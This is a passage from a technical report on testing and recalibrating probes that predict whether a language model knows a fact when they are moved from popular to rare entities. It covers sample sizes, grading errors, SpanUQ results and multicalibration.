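3. Using popular entities only, train the predictor, fit its calibration curve and choose its threshold. Settings such as the layer a probe reads should also come from popular entities.
4. Without changing anything, test the predictor on new popular entities and on each rarer stratum, with the same relations in the same proportions.
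5. Repeat the experiment with some relations left out of training.
6. Train another predictor on all strata, with the same total number of training questions, and test it on the same test questions.

The popularity measure has to be chosen before testing, because different measures can give opposite results, and a researcher who tried several could pick whichever gave the most striking one. Abdallah and colleagues grouped multiple-choice answers by the popularity of the option the model chose. Confidence was high in every group, but accuracy fell sharply when the chosen option was popular, so overconfidence was greatest there. Grouping the same kind of data by subject popularity could instead show the greatest overconfidence for rare subjects. Subject popularity is the natural choice for a predictor that sees only the question, because it is available before the model answers.

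Splitting the data by entity matters when a dataset has several questions about each one. With five per entity, as in the KEEN study, randomly assigning 80% of the questions to training would leave more than 99% of the test questions about entities that also appear in training. A probe could then score well by memorizing how the model did on each entity. Questions about different subjects can also test the same fact, such as whom Marie Curie married and whom Pierre Curie married. Gekhman and colleagues filtered their data so that no fact appeared in both sets. Their probe did nearly as well with 1,000 training questions (250 for each of four relations) as with 2,000, so this experiment does not need a large set of popular questions.

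Matching relations across strata prevents us from mistaking a change of subject matter for an effect of popularity, as could happen in the earlier example with birth years and record labels.

The test sets should keep their natural mix of right and wrong answers. Many of the studies described earlier balanced the two. Balancing makes probes easier to compare, but it removes the drop in base accuracy from popular to rare facts, which a calibration test needs to include.

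| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| New popular entities and rare entities, same predictor and relations | Popularity | The total effect of moving to rarer entities |
| Familiar and left-out relations, same stratum | Relation | Reliance on relations seen in training |
| Popular-only and all-strata training, same rare questions | Training data | How much of the loss rare training examples would repair |
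| The predictor and page views alone, same stratum | Information used | What the predictor adds to popularity |

If base accuracy is the only problem, AUROC will be about the same in the popular and rare strata, but predictions for rare questions will be too high. The odds correction, using the accuracy measured on graded rare answers, should then make predictions match observed accuracy at every score level. A correct average is not enough, because a predictor that gives every rare question the same score could also achieve it.

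If the predictor has lost its ability to rank questions by whether the model will answer them correctly, its AUROC will be lower within the rare stratum. The predictor trained on all strata helps to explain the drop. If it ranks the same rare questions well, the hidden states contain useful information that the predictor trained on popular entities didn't learn to use. If it also ranks them badly, the hidden states may lack that information, or the training data may include too few rare questions that the model answers correctly. At 5% accuracy, 1,000 rare training questions include only about 50 of these.

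A predictor that depends on popularity will have a high AUROC when the strata are pooled but do little better than page views within each stratum, like the predictor described earlier whose pooled AUROC was 0.81. Page views should be the baseline within the popular stratum too, because that stratum may range from 10,000 to several million views a month, and fame alone can rank questions better there than among entities that are all obscure. A fall in AUROC from the popular stratum to the rare one could simply reflect the narrower range of popularity among rare entities.

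### How many rare questions a test needs

Suppose the rare stratum has 400 questions and the model answers 5% correctly. That gives 20 right answers and 380 wrong ones. The AUROC compares 7,600 pairs, but each of the 20 right answers appears in 380 of them, so the pairs provide much less information than their number suggests. The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error (SE) as

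SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)

where A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of right answers and n₀ the number of wrong ones. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) is the approximate chance that two random right answers both outscore one wrong answer. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) is the approximate chance that one right answer outscores two wrong ones. For an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711, so

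SE² = (0.16 + 0.51 + 26.95) / 7,600 ≈ 0.0036

The standard error is therefore about 0.06, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. That interval is too wide to tell whether the predictor ranks rare questions nearly as well as popular ones or much worse. With 400 popular questions at 50% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.022.

With only 20 right answers, the standard error would stay at about 0.06 no matter how many wrong answers were added. Halving it takes about 80 right answers, which at 5% accuracy means 1,600 questions.

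Testing two predictors on the same questions makes their comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set of questions affects both. If their AUROC estimates correlate at 0.7, the standard error of the difference is about 0.047, compared with 0.085 for two independent test sets of this size. If the test has several questions about each entity, the standard error should be estimated by resampling entities rather than individual questions, because answers about the same entity tend to be right or wrong together.

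Average calibration is much easier to measure than AUROC. With 400 questions, an accuracy of 5% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. A test of this size would easily show that a mean prediction of 25% is too high, but could not show that the AUROC had fallen from 0.85 to 0.80.

### Grading errors

When right answers are this scarce, a small grading error can change the result. Suppose the grader wrongly accepts 2% of the model's wrong answers. Among the 380 wrong answers, that adds about 8 false "right" labels to the 20 true ones, so measured accuracy rises from 5% to 7%. If those 8 answers have the same scores as other wrong answers, the measured AUROC is

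(20 × 0.80 + 8 × 0.50) / 28 ≈ 0.71

In a popular stratum with 200 right and 200 wrong answers, the same 2% error rate adds only 4 false labels and lowers the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.79. Grading errors alone would therefore make the predictor look much worse at ranking rare questions than popular ones. The 2% rate is realistic, since ChatGPT's grades in the *Head-to-Tail* study disagreed with human judgement about that often, counting errors in both directions.

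Automatic matching can also produce such errors. Under the PopQA grading rule in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the response "a writer, not an actor" would count as correct if the listed occupation is "actor", because it contains that word.

Rejecting right answers does less harm to the AUROC. If the grader rejected 5 of the 20 right answers because Wikidata lacked an alternative name, the AUROC would only fall from 0.80 to about 0.796, since those 5 would be a tiny part of the "wrong" group. But measured accuracy would fall from 5% to 3.75%, and the test would have only 15 right answers left.

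Checking all 28 answers marked right does not take long. Someone should also check a random sample of the answers marked wrong to estimate how many right ones the grader missed. The checkers should not see the predictor's scores, which might influence their judgement in doubtful cases.

### SpanUQ by popularity

SpanUQ is one of the few probes with published results for separate popularity bands. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (*SPANUQ*, 2026) designed it to find individual claims in a long response and estimate how uncertain the model is about each. It has about 25 million parameters and reads the hidden states of a frozen language model, Qwen3 14B in the main experiments.

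To label the claims, the researchers sampled 20 more responses to the same prompt and had a language model judge whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or did not mention it. The label is the share of contradictions among the responses that took a position:

uncertainty = contradictions / (contradictions + supports)

The AUROC measures how well the probe separates claims with an uncertainty of at least 0.5 from the rest. For biographies, Zhang and colleagues reported it by the subject's monthly Wikipedia page views.

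| Popularity | Page views a month | Biographies | Claims | Mean uncertainty | AUROC | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | over 100,000 | 52 | 1,386 | 0.293 | 0.953 | 0.111 |
| Torso | 10,000–100,000 | 84 | 2,150 | 0.322 | 0.951 | 0.128 |
| Tail | under 10,000 | 64 | 1,416 | 0.311 | 0.937 | 0.137 |

The probe ranked claims about tail entities nearly as well as claims about head entities. The share of wrongly ordered pairs rose by about a third, from 4.7% for head entities to 6.3% for tail entities. With 64 tail biographies and about 22 claims in each, this difference could be due to chance.

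Zhang and colleagues trained their probe on biographies from all popularity levels, including tail entities, so their result shows how such a probe performs at each level. They suggest that hidden states carry meaningful uncertainty signals even for entities outside the training distribution. The people in the test set may have been new to the probe, but it had already trained on other obscure people. Retraining the probe without torso and tail biographies would show how much it depends on them.

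The test set also removes most of the change in base rate. In the original training data, mean uncertainty was 0.16 for head entities and 0.48 for tail entities, but the researchers balanced the test set across levels of uncertainty, which brought the means to 0.293 and 0.311. A probe that had learned the average uncertainty of popular entities would be badly miscalibrated on a natural sample of rare ones, but this test set would hide most of the error. Selecting test data by uncertainty may also have made claims easier or harder to rank than in a natural sample.

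The labels measure consistency, not correctness, so a false claim that the model repeats in all 20 responses gets an uncertainty label of zero. Five people independently judged 2,000 of the claims, and their judgements agreed with the labels 89.4% of the time when Zhang and colleagues split the labels at 0.5. Among claims with high uncertainty labels, 22.3% were correct.

According to those human judgements, discarding the 20% of claims with the highest SpanUQ scores reduced the error rate among the remaining claims from 18.6% to 10.5%. This result combines all popularity levels and prompt types. Repeating the calculation for each popularity band would show whether the remaining claims about obscure people are as reliable as those about famous ones.

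### Evidence from other kinds of shift

A search of arXiv preprints found no study that trains and calibrates a knowledge predictor only on popular entities and then tests it on rare ones. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but no one seems to have measured how much calibration and ranking worsen under this shift. The closest evidence comes from other changes between training and test data.

*Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) comes closest on popularity, although it tests item recommendation rather than factual question answering. It reports results for 1,312 cases in which the right recommendation was an unpopular item. The best uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.547 for detecting errors in these cases, compared with 0.628 on the full set they came from. But 870 of the 1,312 cases came from one dataset, and the best method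 differed between datasets. The cases were also chosen by the popularity of the right answer, which is not available to a knowledge predictor in advance.

Moving a probe to a different dataset can reduce its performance much more. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) compared probes trained on the test dataset with probes trained on another one. Training on another dataset lowered the AUROC by 0.299 for probes on hidden states, but by only 0.131 for probes on the entropy of attention heads, which measures how widely each head spreads its attention. An untrained average of the same entropies did as well as the transferred probe. Datasets differ in topic and wording as well as in the popularity of their entities, so 0.299 is not an estimate of the loss on rare facts. The results still suggest including an untrained signal in the comparison, since a probe could lose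 its whole advantage over one.

The direction of the shift can matter too. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on long responses did almost as well on short answers as probes trained on short answers. But on long responses, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 AUROC lower than those trained on long responses, however many short answers they were trained on. If popularity behaves similarly, good transfer from rare to popular entities would be little evidence of good transfer from popular to rare ones, and collecting more popular questions would not make up for a lack of rare ones.

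### Calibrating each stratum separately

The simplest remedy is to grade some rare answers and fit a separate calibration curve for each stratum. A curve with two fitted numbers, a and b, is often enough:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The fitted value of b also helps diagnose the problem. If b is 1, only the base rate changes, and the formula becomes the odds correction. If b is 0, the score carries no information in that stratum, and every question gets the stratum's base accuracy. If b is between 0 and 1, the score is still useful but weaker evidence than it was among popular questions.

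When labels are scarce and the AUROC has not clearly fallen, it is safer to fix b at 1 and fit only a, which amounts to estimating base accuracy. With 400 graded rare questions and a base accuracy of 5%, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points, less than half the margin in the earlier example with unlabelled questions. An estimate of b is much less precise because it depends on how the scores of the 20 right answers differ from those of the wrong ones. Testing the fitted curve requires a second sample of graded rare questions, separate from the one used to fit it.

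Separate calibration curves also require groups that do not overlap. As *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) points out, inputs often belong to several groups at once. A question about an obscure musician's record label belongs to the groups for rare entities, rare relations and music, and each group's curve could give it a different probability. Making a separate stratum for every combination avoids this conflict, but the few correct answers are soon spread across strata too small to use.

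### Popularity as an input

Another option is to give popularity to the predictor as an additional input, as Ni and colleagues did with counts from Wikipedia. In a simple version, logistic regression combines the original score s with the logarithm of page views v:

log odds = a + b × s + c × log v + d × s × log v

The number c lets base accuracy vary with popularity, and d lets the strength of the score as evidence vary with it too. This requires fitting only four numbers, however many strata there are, and the probability estimates at each level of popularity also draw on questions from neighbouring levels.

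The formula still needs labelled questions from the whole range of popularity. If all the labels are about entities with more than 100,000 views a month, predictions for entities with 100 views rely on extending the trend to a range where there are no labels to check it. The trend also differs by relation. In PopQA, accuracy rose with popularity for directors but not for countries, so a single value of c would be wrong for at least one of them. As with any predictor that uses popularity, the result needs testing within each stratum.

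Detommaso and colleagues tested a similar method that uses group membership rather than a continuous measure. The method fits a logistic regression to the original score, with an added constant for each group. On the data used for fitting, each group's mean prediction equals its accuracy, even when groups overlap. But predictions within a group can still be too high at some scores and too low at others.

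### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires calibration at every level of the prediction and within every group on a chosen list. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it to reduce unfairness in decisions such as lending. For a group g and a predicted probability v, the condition is approximately

|accuracy among questions in g with prediction v − v| ≤ α

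where α is the tolerance. The groups may overlap, and the definition allows exceptions for very small sets.

The basic algorithm, as Detommaso and colleagues describe it, starts with any score and a set of labelled questions:

1. Round each prediction to the nearest value on a grid.
2. For every group and every grid value, find the questions in that group with that prediction. Call each such set a cell.
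3. Calculate the gap between accuracy and prediction in each cell, square it, and multiply it by the cell's share of all the questions.
4. Choose the cell with the largest result and change its predictions to its accuracy, rounded to the grid.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the remaining error in every group is below the tolerance.

Suppose the original prediction is 0.80 for each of 400 questions, divided equally among four types. The groups on the list are all questions, rare entities and tail relations. Each column shows the predictions after one update.

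| Type of question | Accuracy | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular entity, common relation | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Popular entity, tail relation | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rare entity, common relation | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Rare entity, tail relation | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

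The algorithm starts with rare entities, which have an average accuracy of 0.25. A separate calibration for rare entities would stop there, leaving confidence too low for common relations and too high for tail relations. The third update corrects tail relations, which leaves only common relations with a confidence of 0.25, and the fourth corrects those. The updates must end because each one reduces the mean squared error on the labelled questions, and Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds.

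A multicalibrated predictor can still rank questions poorly within a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The probabilities are calibrated for the community, but its creditworthy members cannot get loans. Similarly, predicting 0.05 for every rare question fails to separate the questions the model can answer from the rest. To prevent this, the list of groups needs one that picks out the answerable questions, such as those about rare entities whose nationality is obvious from their names. Group membership also has to be known when the question arrives, which rules out groups based on pair frequency.

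### How well multicalibration works

Detommaso and colleagues tried multicalibration with four language models on six question sets. The initial score was the probability the model assigned to "True" rather than "False" when judging an answer. They formed groups by clustering similar prompts or by asking a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerned mathematics, but none of the groups were based on popularity.

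The basic algorithm often fitted chance patterns in small cells, so they modified it in four ways. The new version:

- uses all predictions above or below a value, instead of only those equal to it, to make the cells larger
- applies the two-number log-odds correction within the chosen cell instead of a constant shift
- stops when the Brier score no longer improves on a separate validation set
- stops if the next cell to be corrected contains too few questions

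These are average Brier scores with groups based on clusters. Lower is better.

| Method | TriviaQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.280 | 0.305 | 0.476 |
| Two-number correction, no groups | 0.201 | 0.228 | 0.204 |
| Logistic regression with groups | 0.198 | 0.224 | 0.205 |
| Basic multicalibration | 0.208 | 0.252 | 0.305 |
| Modified multicalibration | 0.197 | 0.225 | 0.202 |

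Almost all of the improvement came from ordinary recalibration with labelled answers. Using groups lowered the Brier score by at most another 0.004 on these six sets, and the basic algorithm did worse than the two-number correction on all of them. The logistic regression was about as good as the modified algorithm and is much simpler.

The benefit of using groups is clearer when calibration is measured within each subject. For MMLU questions on law, the root mean square calibration gap was 36 percentage points for the original score, 10 after the two-number correction and 9 after modified multicalibration. Modified multicalibration beat the two-number correction in all 16 subjects, usually by a small amount. It may help more with popularity strata, because the model's accuracy can differ between them by 40 percentage points or more, but nobody seems to have tested this.

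Multicalibration guarantees calibration only on new prompts from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Multicalibrating on popular questions therefore does not guarantee calibration on a held-out rare stratum, however many groups are used.

### The cost in labelled rare questions

Small groups also get a weaker guarantee. Detommaso and colleagues allow the average squared gap within a group to be as large as α divided by the group's share of the data. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be about 4.5 percentage points for a group that makes up half the data, but 14 points for one that makes up 5%. A 14-point gap is serious when base accuracy is only 5%. Labelling equal numbers of questions from each popularity stratum avoids this problem.

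Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most a number of labelled examples proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Adding more groups costs little, but reducing the smallest share from 50% to 5% raises the bound about 32-fold. Halving α raises it 45-fold. These are worst-case bounds for one algorithm, so they are useful for comparing costs but not for choosing a sample size.

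*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) gives a sharper result for average calibration error ε. If the number of groups can grow as the target error shrinks, the number of labelled examples has to grow roughly as 1/ε³, so halving the error takes eight times as many examples. With a small, fixed list of groups, the number grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many. Popularity strata and a few relations are a fixed list, so the 1/ε² rate applies.

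The method that achieves the lower rate divides the questions by every combination of groups and predicts the average accuracy in each. It gives every rare question with the same relation the same probability, which discards any ranking the original score provided. Keeping the ranking requires dividing each stratum by score as well. For example, 1,500 rare questions spread evenly over three relations and five score levels would leave 100 questions in each cell, with an average of five right answers per cell at 5% accuracy.

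Computing a predictor's scores requires no labels, so scoring questions before choosing which to label can considerably reduce the number of labels needed. In the earlier threshold example, the predictor accepted 19% of the rare questions, and the model answered 24% of those correctly. Measuring that 24% to within five percentage points takes about 280 graded answers. Labelling rare questions at random would take about 1,500 labels to reach 280 accepted questions, but if the scores are computed first, only accepted questions need to be graded. Those 280 labels measure how reliable the accepted answers are, but not how many correct answers the threshold rejects. Measuring that, or the AUROC, would also require labelling a sample of rejected questions and weighting them by their true share.
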